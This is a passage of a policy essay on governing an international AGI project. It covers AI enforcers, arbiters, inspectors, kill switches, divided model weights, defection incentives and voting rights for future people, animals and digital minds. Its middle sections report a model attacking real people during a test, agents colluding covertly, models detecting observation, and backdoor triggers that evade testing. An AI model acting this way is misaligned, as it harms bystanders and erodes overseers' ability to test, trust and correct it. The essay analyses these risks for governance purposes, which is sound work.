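They would also be hard to reconcile with the principle, which the UK Prime Minister's Office wants all governments to adopt, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, because at the deadline the enforcers would have to refuse orders from the people in charge. One could reply that people had exercised their control in advance by choosing the date. But if human control means that someone can always overrule the AI, the principle allows only enforcers that obey the current board or some other human authority, which could then cancel the handover.

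### What has to stay fixed

Keeping the rules revisable requires making at least one of them permanent, which is a more concrete form of MacAskill's lock-in paradox. If the members can change every rule, including the one on amendments, a temporary majority can abolish all future votes. But if the enforcers protect the amendment rule from everyone, later generations have to live with it even if it works badly.

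Human institutions cope with the problem partly because people can break rules that they cannot lawfully change. South Africa's interim constitution barred any amendment of the Constitutional Principles. If the Principles had led to disaster, politicians, judges and soldiers could still have agreed to break the law and ignore them. People would not have that option if perfectly faithful AI systems enforced the rules.

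A partial answer is to make the fixed part temporary too. The ban on amending the Principles mattered only until the Constitutional Court certified the final text. AI enforcers could likewise lose their authority once the second stage is complete.

It would be hard to confirm that the enforcers had been completely deleted, though, because each would have scattered copies to protect it from sabotage. Drafters could allow only a few copies, in places that every member could inspect. The enforcers would then be easier to remove, but also easier for a member to attack just before the deadline. That is probably the better risk for an interim arrangement, because people can still negotiate another handover if the first one fails.

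### Can anyone build a reliable enforcer yet?

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

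An enforcer's most important task would be a handover it had never carried out. Even if it behaved well in training and tests, it might not do so during the real handover.

A model can act harmfully even when it seems able to identify the harm. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

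Finnveden and colleagues propose that supervisors check separately whether an AI knows what the institution wants and whether it is motivated to do it. Mythos 5 could often have passed the first check and failed the second. An AI enforcer might explain the sunset clause accurately and then find a bad reason to ignore it.

Their other safeguards also look weaker now. They rely on AI systems to supervise one another, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents secretly working together before an attack. Majority votes help only if the voters make different mistakes. If all eleven copies of an enforcer share a flaw from training, they may all vote the wrong way.

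Testing the AI would also be difficult. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models have become so good at recognising when people are watching that developers are losing the ability to learn how they would behave unobserved. This is one person's judgement, but the parties would need to know about that unobserved behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues expected that testers at least as capable as the model would notice any clues that gave a test away. They also hoped that tools for reading a model's internal computations would reveal its intentions, which would be the best evidence if the tools became good enough.

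None of this refutes their argument. They described what a powerful institution could achieve with enough time and money, whereas today's companies build models quickly while competing with one another.

### If enforcement stays unreliable

The first stage is less likely to become permanent if AI enforcement is unreliable. A board that could not trust its AI would still need people to enforce the rules, and those people could refuse its orders. The AI might also drift until it no longer protected the interim rules. But the end of the first stage would not necessarily lead to the second. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, the most likely result is rule by misaligned AI.

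It also makes a self-enforcing sunset clause less credible. Weaker countries that accepted poor interim terms because they trusted the enforcers might find in 2036 that the enforcers did nothing or obeyed the board after all.

Moderately reliable AI would probably help a board that wanted to stay in power more than it would help the parties waiting for a handover. The board could correct its AI enforcers' failures as it used them every day, but the handover would happen only once, against the wishes of the strongest member, and nobody could be sure beforehand that it would work. The parties could reduce this disadvantage by transferring authority in small steps, perhaps one data centre a year, so that any failure would be discovered while the other members still had some bargaining power.

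For the next few years, the parties would be wise to use AI to detect breaches but leave the use of force to people, who would also control safeguards such as kill switches. People could then still refuse to use force, but the sunset clause would depend on them keeping their promises.

This protection may not last. MIRI wants methods for aligning superintelligence to work before the world builds it, and MacAskill would use his project's lead to gain time at crucial points. If researchers learn to align AI reliably in that time, they will also have created the means to make an interim board permanent. The members should therefore agree on whom the enforcers will obey, and when that obedience will end, before anyone knows how to build enforcers whose loyalty cannot be changed.

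## Who could hold the parties to the second stage?

Even a settlement with loyal AI enforcers needs someone to decide whether the deadline has arrived and whether the parties have met the agreed terms. South Africa's final constitution could not come into force until the Constitutional Court certified it, so the politicians who wanted it had to satisfy the judges. An arbiter for AI may not have the same leverage, because the strongest party will often prefer the interim rules. A country with 52 percent of the votes on the interim board, for example, might welcome an arbiter's refusal to certify the new terms.

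The drafters could reverse the default, so that the interim board would lose its authority on the agreed date unless the arbiter had certified new terms. A caretaker board with a more even division of votes would then take over, so the leader would lose voting power by refusing to agree to new terms.

Holding the parties to the second stage involves four jobs: declaring that its trigger has arrived, verifying that the parties are complying, assessing whether the final terms respect the agreed principles, and enforcing the handover. South Africa's judges only had to assess the terms, because the timetable was already fixed, the Assembly met in public, and officials and soldiers accepted the result.

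### Declaring the trigger

A panel with the first of these jobs can disappear, as one commercial contract shows. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2019 arrangement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

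In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify the achievement of AGI, but only after OpenAI had declared it. The panel's role lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

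The two companies were free to replace an uncertain event with fixed dates if that suited them both. In an AI treaty, a similar change could hurt countries that were waiting for the trigger and had no vote on it. The drafters should therefore let the panel act without being invited and make its role as hard to amend as the South African Court's was.

The experts would also need an agreed way to measure AI capabilities. At a Security Council meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common measurement standards, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without such standards, experts chosen by rival governments could test the same model and honestly disagree about whether it was AGI.

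The UN already has a panel of scientists whose rules make it look fairly independent. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and do not need UN approval for their findings. No more than two may have the same nationality. But the panel assesses existing research, cannot set or enforce rules, and may consider only non-military AI.

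The panel also lacks political support from the US, whose backing an arbiter would need most. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2 in February 2026, with the US and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the related UN dialogue a "significant overreach". Ukraine abstained because it doubted the independence of the Russian nominee.

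Extending the panel's work to military AI would be harder still. The US and Russia both voted against a resolution on that subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The panel could still help by defining terms before a dispute begins, but it seems a poor choice to rule that an American project has reached AGI.

### Verifying compliance

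An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have far better access than a scientific panel, at least while the host country cooperated. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when the host country stops cooperating, as happened in Iran. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. In the latest quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

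The agency could tell its board that it had lost track of the uranium, which is more useful than false reassurance, but it could not force its way in. The strikes had also ended the inspections that might have shown how well the attack worked, so governments that enforce an AI treaty by bombing data centres should expect to know less afterwards. A year and a half without inspections would be worse under an AI treaty, because a developer could train several new models in that time.

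MIRI's draft includes an inspectorate but leaves the final judgement to the parties. A government accused of a breach would have five days to respond to an inquiry. The Executive Council could then act as a "neutral arbitrator", but because it needs consensus, the US or China could block a finding against itself. The Council would also review whether military action against a suspected superintelligence project had been necessary and proportionate.

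Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want UN members to consider something closer to an independent inspectorate, a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is one published copy of their statement. This body would cover two of the four jobs. The US, China and the UK had not signed the statement.

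National AI security institutes could supply the technical staff. Britain's institute already tests frontier models, including Mythos 5. But an institute works for its own government, which might be the one accused of cheating, and it usually needs the developer's cooperation. Several institutes could test the same model and publish their results separately, so that no single government could hide a bad result.

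Britain has also offered to be an "honest broker". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham cited the country's relations with the US, the EU and China, and its institute's expertise. These qualify Britain well to organise talks on the Manchester Compact, but much less well to decide a dispute between the US and China, because Britain is a close American ally and, as a founder of MacAskill's project, would have a financial stake in the ruling.

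### Could an AI system be the judge?

An AI arbiter could read both sides' secret training records inside a sealed facility, report only whether each had complied, and then be deleted. Human inspectors would find this very difficult to do. Governments might show an AI arbiter things they would never show a rival's officials.

If an AI system were to enforce the second stage, the parties would first have to agree on who trained it. The most capable developers are American and Chinese, and either side's developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when a particular signal appears in its input. Ordinary testing would probably miss it. If the signal were a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possibilities, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 30 million years.

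Rivals could train the arbiter together from scratch, with each side inspecting the data and code and keeping a copy of every version. Or each could train its own, and a verdict would count only if both systems agreed. Disagreements would go to human judges. But two systems trained on much of the same public text might share mistakes, and a side that expected to lose could build an arbiter that never agreed with the other side's.

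Both sides could also test the systems on old disputes with the names removed, such as whether South Africa's provinces had "substantially less" power. This would reveal crude favouritism, but not how an arbiter would behave in a case that decided who controlled superintelligence. For now, AI seems better suited to finding facts for human judges than to replacing them.

The ratings below are rough judgements about the position in late 2026:

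| Candidate | Independence | Technical access | Power to enforce | Most useful job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Depends on who appoints it | Whatever the parties allow | None | Declaring the trigger |
| UN scientific panel | Fairly high | Low | None | Defining terms |
| IAEA-style inspectorate | Medium | High while the host cooperates | Can report a breach | Verifying compliance |
| National AI institutes | Low in their own government's disputes | High | Little outside their own country | Testing models |
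| Britain as broker | Medium | Medium, through its institute | Little | Arranging talks |
| AI arbiter | Unproven | Potentially very high | None unless it controls enforcers | Examining secret records |

None of the six is an obvious choice to judge whether the final terms respect the agreed principles. A panel of human judges, appointed before anyone knew who would lead, would come closest to the South African model. Inspectors and institutes could give the judges the facts, but none of the six could make a great power obey the ruling.

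### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's note for Forethought relies on physical safeguards instead of an arbiter. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

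The aim is to stop the US from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. Each founder has an equal say in unlocking the weights, so America's 52 percent of the votes would give it no extra power over that decision. But the draft treaty includes only the division of computing power, so the founders would have to add the kill switches and the divided weights.

A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a way of dividing a secret such as an encryption key. Suppose any two of three members should be able to recover the key. The key is a number, say 7, and a straight line is drawn on a graph so that it crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each member receives a different point on the line. Any two members can combine their points to determine the line and find the 7, but one member can't do it alone because a line through a single point could cross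 the axis at any height. To require six of nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

Encryption protects stored weights very well, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of those chips would be in the US. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a 2025 paper, cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to protect weights from a determined state without government help. In this case, the US government might steal the weights it is supposed to guard. Specialised chips could make copying harder, and foreign inspectors could watch for it, but once the US had a decrypted copy, it would no longer need the other founders' keys.

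Kill switches have a similar weakness. American soldiers could disconnect the switches before anyone used them, and the other founders could then shut down only their own half of the computing power. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for running AI models, the US could replace the lost half in about nine months. It might not have to wait, because it could run stolen weights in commercial data centres that had no switches.

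MacAskill concedes that the US might reject shared switches. The footnotes describe a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be easier for the US to accept, but the other founders couldn't destroy any American-owned chips.

More switches also increase the risk of an unjustified shutdown. If each of nine founders had a 1 percent chance a year of triggering a shutdown by mistake or through blackmail, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one such shutdown in five years would be 36 percent. Requiring two founders to act in the same year would reduce this to about 2 percent, though it would make a justified shutdown slower.

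These safeguards would still be worth having. To avoid the second stage, the US would have to seize buildings or steal weights, which is much harder to explain away than postponing a meeting. The safeguards might also delay the US for months. Whether that is enough depends on what the other countries could do in that time.

### When a promise enforces itself

A leader may keep its promise without an arbiter if breaking it is a bad gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honouring the deal is worth 40 to the leader, while defecting is worth 100 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. If *p* is the chance of success, defecting is worth 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, or 10 + 90*p*. The leader therefore keeps its promise only if *p* is at most one third.

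A growing lead raises *p*. If *p* starts at 10 percent when AGI arrives and rises by half each year, defecting is worth 19 at first, about 30 after two years, and slightly more than 40 after three, when *p* is nearly 34 percent. MacAskill's draft allows up to five years for the definitive arrangements, by which time *p* would be 76 percent.

| Change to the example | Highest *p* at which the promise holds | Time until *p* exceeds it |
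|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 3.0 years |
| Success becomes worth 200 | 16% | 1.1 years |
| Supply-chain leverage halves *p* throughout | 33% | 4.7 years |
| Early benefits make honouring worth 60 | 56% | 4.2 years |
| Mutual vulnerability makes failure cost 50 | 60% | 4.4 years |
| All three remedies together | 73% | 6.6 years |

**Supply-chain leverage** makes defection less likely to succeed. For example, the Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines. But MacAskill also lists guaranteed chip supplies among the reasons for the US to join. If the US received all the chips before the handover, its allies would lose their best threat. They could instead deliver the chips in instalments and hold back a large share until after the handover.

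Early benefits help hold the leader to the second stage only if it would lose them by defecting. It would lose continued access to foreign markets and researchers, for example, but would keep a payment it had already received. Benefits that start early also give the leader some experience of what it stands to lose.

With mutual vulnerability, other countries could do serious damage to a leader that tried to seize control and failed, perhaps by attacking its data centres. This is the most dangerous remedy, because a false alarm could start a war. The leader's vulnerability may also disappear if it uses AI to build better defences.

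The leader's attitude to risk also matters. If it cared about orders of magnitude, as the governments do in Forethought's bargaining example, the original promise would hold until *p* reached about 60 percent. A reckless or overconfident leader might break it much sooner. The model also represents defection as a single dramatic act, but a real government could start with small breaches, each too minor to make its allies cut off the chips.

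Inspectors would be useful here even without any power of their own. Suppose a secret defection would succeed half the time, but only a quarter of the time if the other members responded within a week. Detecting it early enough for that response would cut the value of defecting from 55 to 32.5, below the 40 for honouring the deal. The members would have to agree on the response beforehand, perhaps an automatic halt to chip deliveries as soon as inspectors reported a breach. Under MacAskill's draft, however, the members would have to vote before any enforcement, and the US could block it.

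## Who has a say in the final settlement?

Inspectors and automatic penalties could make the parties carry out the second stage, but the parties might not be the right people to decide it. MacAskill's project would start with nine governments as its constituents, meaning those entitled to a say in the final settlement, yet that settlement might bind eight billion people, their descendants and perhaps conscious machines.

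### Voting on who may vote

If governments want a referendum on the final settlement, they first have to decide who can vote in it. If they hold an earlier referendum on that question, they have to decide who can vote in that one, and so on without end. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that it arises because a democracy needs a rule about membership before it can start to operate.

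*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives the example of a referendum in Northern Ireland. Voters might support staying in the United Kingdom, but an Irish nationalist would object that the disputed border had decided who could vote. Arrhenius quotes the political theorist F. G. Whelan, who concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot itself settle disputes about boundaries. Arrhenius replies that a democratic ideal can still help people compare possible electorates, even if it doesn't give them a workable procedure. The drafters of an AI settlement would have to name the first electorate without a vote, but some choices would still be more democratic than others.

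The political scientist Robert Dahl gave early versions of the two main principles for deciding who gets a say. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. The all-subjected principle gives a say to all adults who must obey the decisions. Arrhenius imagines an American referendum that puts a nuclear test next to the Mexican border, where the fallout would harm only Mexicans. The all-affected principle gives the Mexicans a say, but the all-subjected principle, at least on a narrow reading, does not, because they don't have to obey American law.

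Whelan objected that the all-affected principle would need a different electorate for every decision. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, avoids this by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. He thinks including people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they would vote at random. The 1995 conference on nuclear weapons suggests otherwise, since many countries with no nuclear programme traded their votes for aid.

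Miller objects that having a lot at stake doesn't always entitle someone to a vote. Job candidates care very much about who gets the job, but they are entitled to fair consideration, not a seat on the selection committee. He finds the all-subjected principle more plausible because laws backed by force shape a person's whole life. Goodin has argued that this principle also includes almost everyone, since states now outlaw terrorism and drug trafficking by foreigners abroad. Miller answers that a remote chance of prosecution is not the kind of subjection that matters.

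Most of this dispute disappears if a settlement binds everyone, because the all-subjected and all-affected principles then both imply a worldwide electorate. If a treaty only limits its members' own training runs, the all-subjected principle gives a say to the members' citizens, while the all-affected principle probably gives one to everybody. But MIRI's draft lets its parties act against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. A division of space resources would also bind everyone, since it would forbid latecomers from taking what others had received.

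Another way to fix a mismatch between the people who decide and the people who must obey is to keep the electorate and narrow the area or subjects its decisions cover, as Miller points out. Nine governments could therefore decide by themselves how to run their own project, provided they left other countries alone.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar's case for a coalition of democracies over a global democracy rests on feasibility, moral diversity and the risk of authoritarian rule.

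In their argument about diversity, they count people in powers of ten. Replacing a single ruler with 100 million people gains eight powers of ten, while adding the rest of the world to the nine founders' roughly 700 million people gains only about one. Forethought adds that even a global democracy would leave out most beings that matter morally, because most of them are animals, digital minds or people who do not exist yet.

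Counting people by powers of ten makes any tenfold cut look small. If the US took the vote away from nine-tenths of its citizens, the number who could vote would fall by only one power of ten. Few people would accept that, even if the remaining tenth held every moral view found in the country.

The founders' populations are also far from a random sample of the world, since none of the nine founders is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Seven hundred million people chosen at random would probably hold almost every view found in the world, in about the same proportions. But a view that most Nigerians or Indians hold might have some supporters in Germany or Japan and still never win a vote there.

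Their evidence on authoritarianism is the 24-country survey, from which they put support for strong-leader or military rule at 64 percent overall and 31 percent in the likely member countries. But the survey's publisher, Pew Research Center, gives a median of 31 percent across all 24 countries in *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), with a range from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India.

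MacAskill and Hadshar probably weighted the countries by population, which would make India about two-fifths of the total. If so, the figure for the other 23 countries would be about 49 percent. Population weights are reasonable if each person has one vote, but if each country had one vote, the median would be the better guide, and it is no higher than the figure for the likely members.

The survey is also a poor test of who should join. The Independent gives figures of 32 percent for the US and 37 percent for the UK, so Sweden would qualify well before either. People who like a strong leader at home might strongly oppose a foreign one. When Pew Research Center asked people what would improve their democracy, no more than 1 percent in any country suggested replacing democracy. Riccardi's *Democracy’s appeal is slipping* reports that all 24 countries surveyed were democracies, so the results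 cannot show what people in China think.

People outside the coalition can object that it would rule them without giving them a vote. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments formal power, and would instead offer their countries benefits and promises of sovereignty. These offers would answer the objection if the coalition left outsiders alone, but the argument starts from the possibility that the project becomes a world government, which would govern them too. A Chinese citizen who has no real vote at home would then have no vote in the world government either.

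The last argument, feasibility, is the best of the three, but it mainly supports a coalition for the first stage. Goodin (2010) notes in *Global democracy* that countries extended the vote to everyone late in their history. Early steps towards democracy included limiting rulers' arbitrary power and making them accountable. A coalition could follow the same order. However, rulers who widened the vote often needed the excluded people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a project with AGI might not need them.

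The founders would therefore have to promise the wider vote at the start. The treaty could require both the members and a majority of outsiders to approve the final settlement. Either side could then block it, so the treaty would also need a default rule that did not favour the members, such as ending their authority over outsiders on the agreed date.

### People who do not exist yet, and animals

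Future people cannot vote, although a final settlement would affect them more than anyone. Goodin considers guardians, who already act for children and for adults who cannot act for themselves. A good guardian has to know what the other person needs and care enough to act on it. Parents usually do both for their children, but it is much harder to do either for people who will live centuries from now.

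If every couple has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin gives 256, which is the figure for eight generations.) Each of those descendants will have 1,024 ancestors from today's generation, so nobody alive today will feel specially responsible for them.

He therefore prefers public offices, such as a Commissioner for the Future who can complain when a government breaks specific duties to later generations. Some writers would reserve seats in parliament. A majority could abolish either, and Goodin argues that doing so would be undemocratic even if legal.

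He also argues that no electorate may bind its successors, because they are equally entitled to govern themselves. If he is right, later generations should still be able to amend a final settlement. But they could not call back a probe that has left for another galaxy. A commissioner for future people would be most useful with the power to delay irreversible decisions, such as whether to launch one, and would not need a vote on ordinary business.

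Animals cannot vote either. A guardian can observe what hurts them, but getting anyone to act on it is harder. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) remark in a footnote to *Artificial Persons* that almost everyone agrees pigs are sentient, but that this agreement does little to help them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) include help for animals among their aims for a good outcome.

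### The copying problem

Suppose a union has two member countries, one with 10 million people and one with 50 million, and every citizen has one vote. The smaller country has 17 percent of the votes. If it then creates 100 million digital citizens, it will have 110 million of the 160 million votes, or 69 percent, enough even for decisions that need a two-thirds majority.

The larger country could create digital citizens too, and whichever member owned more computers would soon control the union. The new citizens also might not vote independently. Bostrom and Shulman warn that developers may be able to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause. They conclude that societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

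In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Hadshar propose fixing each country's voting weight in advance. In the example, the smaller country would keep 17 percent of the vote however many citizens it created. They apply the rule to biological growth too, since artificial wombs and robot carers might let a country raise children very quickly. They reject equal votes for every country because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US.

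They admit that fixed weights could become very disproportionate. Suppose the smaller country's human population grows by 1 percent a year and the larger country's shrinks by 1 percent. A citizen of the larger country would have about 10 percent more influence than a citizen of the smaller one after five years, twice as much after 35 years, and more than seven times as much after a century. Fixed weights are therefore acceptable for a short interim arrangement, but a lasting one would need regular corrections, perhaps based on the human population alone.

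Such corrections would be fair only if digital citizens were not persons. If they are persons, each resident of the smaller country, human or digital, already has just one-eleventh of the influence of a resident of the larger country.

Fixed weights also don't protect humans from being outvoted within their own country. Digital minds would outnumber the 10 million humans in the smaller country ten to one, and could decide how the country cast its 17 percent. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to control taxes, benefits and property rights.

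Under one proposal, anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If someone made ten copies, eleven minds would share one vote.

| Rule | Smaller country's share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 69% | The country with the most computers wins |
| Fixed national weights | 17% | They ignore later changes in population |
| Copies share their creator's vote | 17% | It doesn't cover new minds that are not copies of a voter |
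| Citizen numbers may grow by at most 1% a year | 18% after ten years | Inspectors have to find every unlicensed mind |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest checking whether such rules are prejudiced by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If parents could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, most societies would probably limit births or make parents pay a deposit. That would make the same limits on digital minds easier to defend. But a child denied a vote because its parents broke the rules would have a fair complaint, and so might a digital mind that was copied illegally.

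### Do digital minds have a claim at all?

The all-subjected principle seems to support AI systems that are enough like people.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma must follow laws and company rules but cannot vote, own property or form political views, because her developer does not want to annoy its customers.

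Nobody knows how to tell whether a real system is like Emma. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) expects people to create AI systems that might reasonably be considered persons, but might just as reasonably be considered far short of personhood. If people grant these systems full rights, they may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests, but if they refuse, they may commit terrible wrongs.

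Researchers also disagree about whether an AI must be conscious to be a person. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI without conscious experience is far short of being one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it could be one, using the philosopher John Rawls's account of citizenship. That account requires a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life, and they argue that neither requires feelings. They don't think current systems have these abilities, and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. Even then, they would not simply extend human rights to AI, because artificial persons would differ so much from humans in their identity and in what keeps them in existence.

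The public argument became sharper in late 2026. On 30 October Pope Leo XIV warned against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights and said that responsibility for their actions must clearly rest with the people who made them, according to AFP's Japanese report (2026). Earlier that month Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, though Business Standard reported that the company is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He also worries that models trained to think their welfare matters would be very hard to control.

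These positions conflict more over welfare than over votes. Anthropic's ban protects its models but gives them no political power. The Pope's concern about responsibility would apply even to a conscious machine, because a developer could design a legal person and then blame it. Suleyman's concern about control is strongest for a system with a seat at the negotiations, because its training would determine what it asked for. Companies also have a financial interest in whether AI systems get a say, because they may want to keep using AI as property or to gain influence through AI voters.

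### Proxies, reserved shares or an open question

A proxy speaks for a group that cannot speak for itself. Proxies suit future people and animals fairly well, but choosing one for digital minds is difficult. The developer knows the system best but has the most to lose from the system's claims. An independent proxy would need access to training records and might still be unable to tell a real preference from one the developer had trained in.

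Reserved shares set aside resources instead of votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for living people. The smallest would give each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, or 0.0008 percent in total for eight billion people. Another would give humanity as a whole about 10 percent. They also propose a compromise in which humans receive 0.01 percent and digital minds that benefit far more from resources receive the rest. Both sides might get nearly everything they wanted, because even a tiny share would make people enormously rich.

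However, a share is only as safe as the institution that protects it. If digital minds later outnumber and outthink humans, they could take back the humans' 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the bargain, but they recognise that designing someone to consent is morally troubling.

Governments could instead leave the status of digital minds open, for example through a freeze modelled on the Antarctic Treaty. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early. They suggest storing copies of early AI systems so that people could compensate those systems later. Compensation would not undo any suffering in the meantime.

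| | Future people | Animals | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Useful for delaying irreversible choices | Useful, if it has real power | Hard to find one who is both informed and independent |
| Reserved share | Works for resources that last | Works for land and habitat | Works even if nobody yet knows how many there will be |
| Open question | Safe only if choices stay reversible | Prolongs harm that is already happening | Avoids rights that are hard to revoke, but may prolong suffering |

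A combination seems best for the first definitive arrangement. Living people would vote, proxies for future people and animals could delay irreversible decisions, and a trust would hold resources for digital minds in case they have a claim. Digital minds would have basic protections but no votes until a later decision. Forethought mentions rights to own property and make contracts as a possible middle course, but warns that some rights could make a gradual AI takeover easier.

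The people who already had votes would then decide whether to admit anyone else, and they would have a reason to refuse. The drafters could limit this conflict of interest by deciding early what evidence would justify admission and by letting an independent panel call a vote on it. They should also set a limit in advance on the voting power any new group could receive, because a government that had already created 100 million digital citizens would not agree to one.
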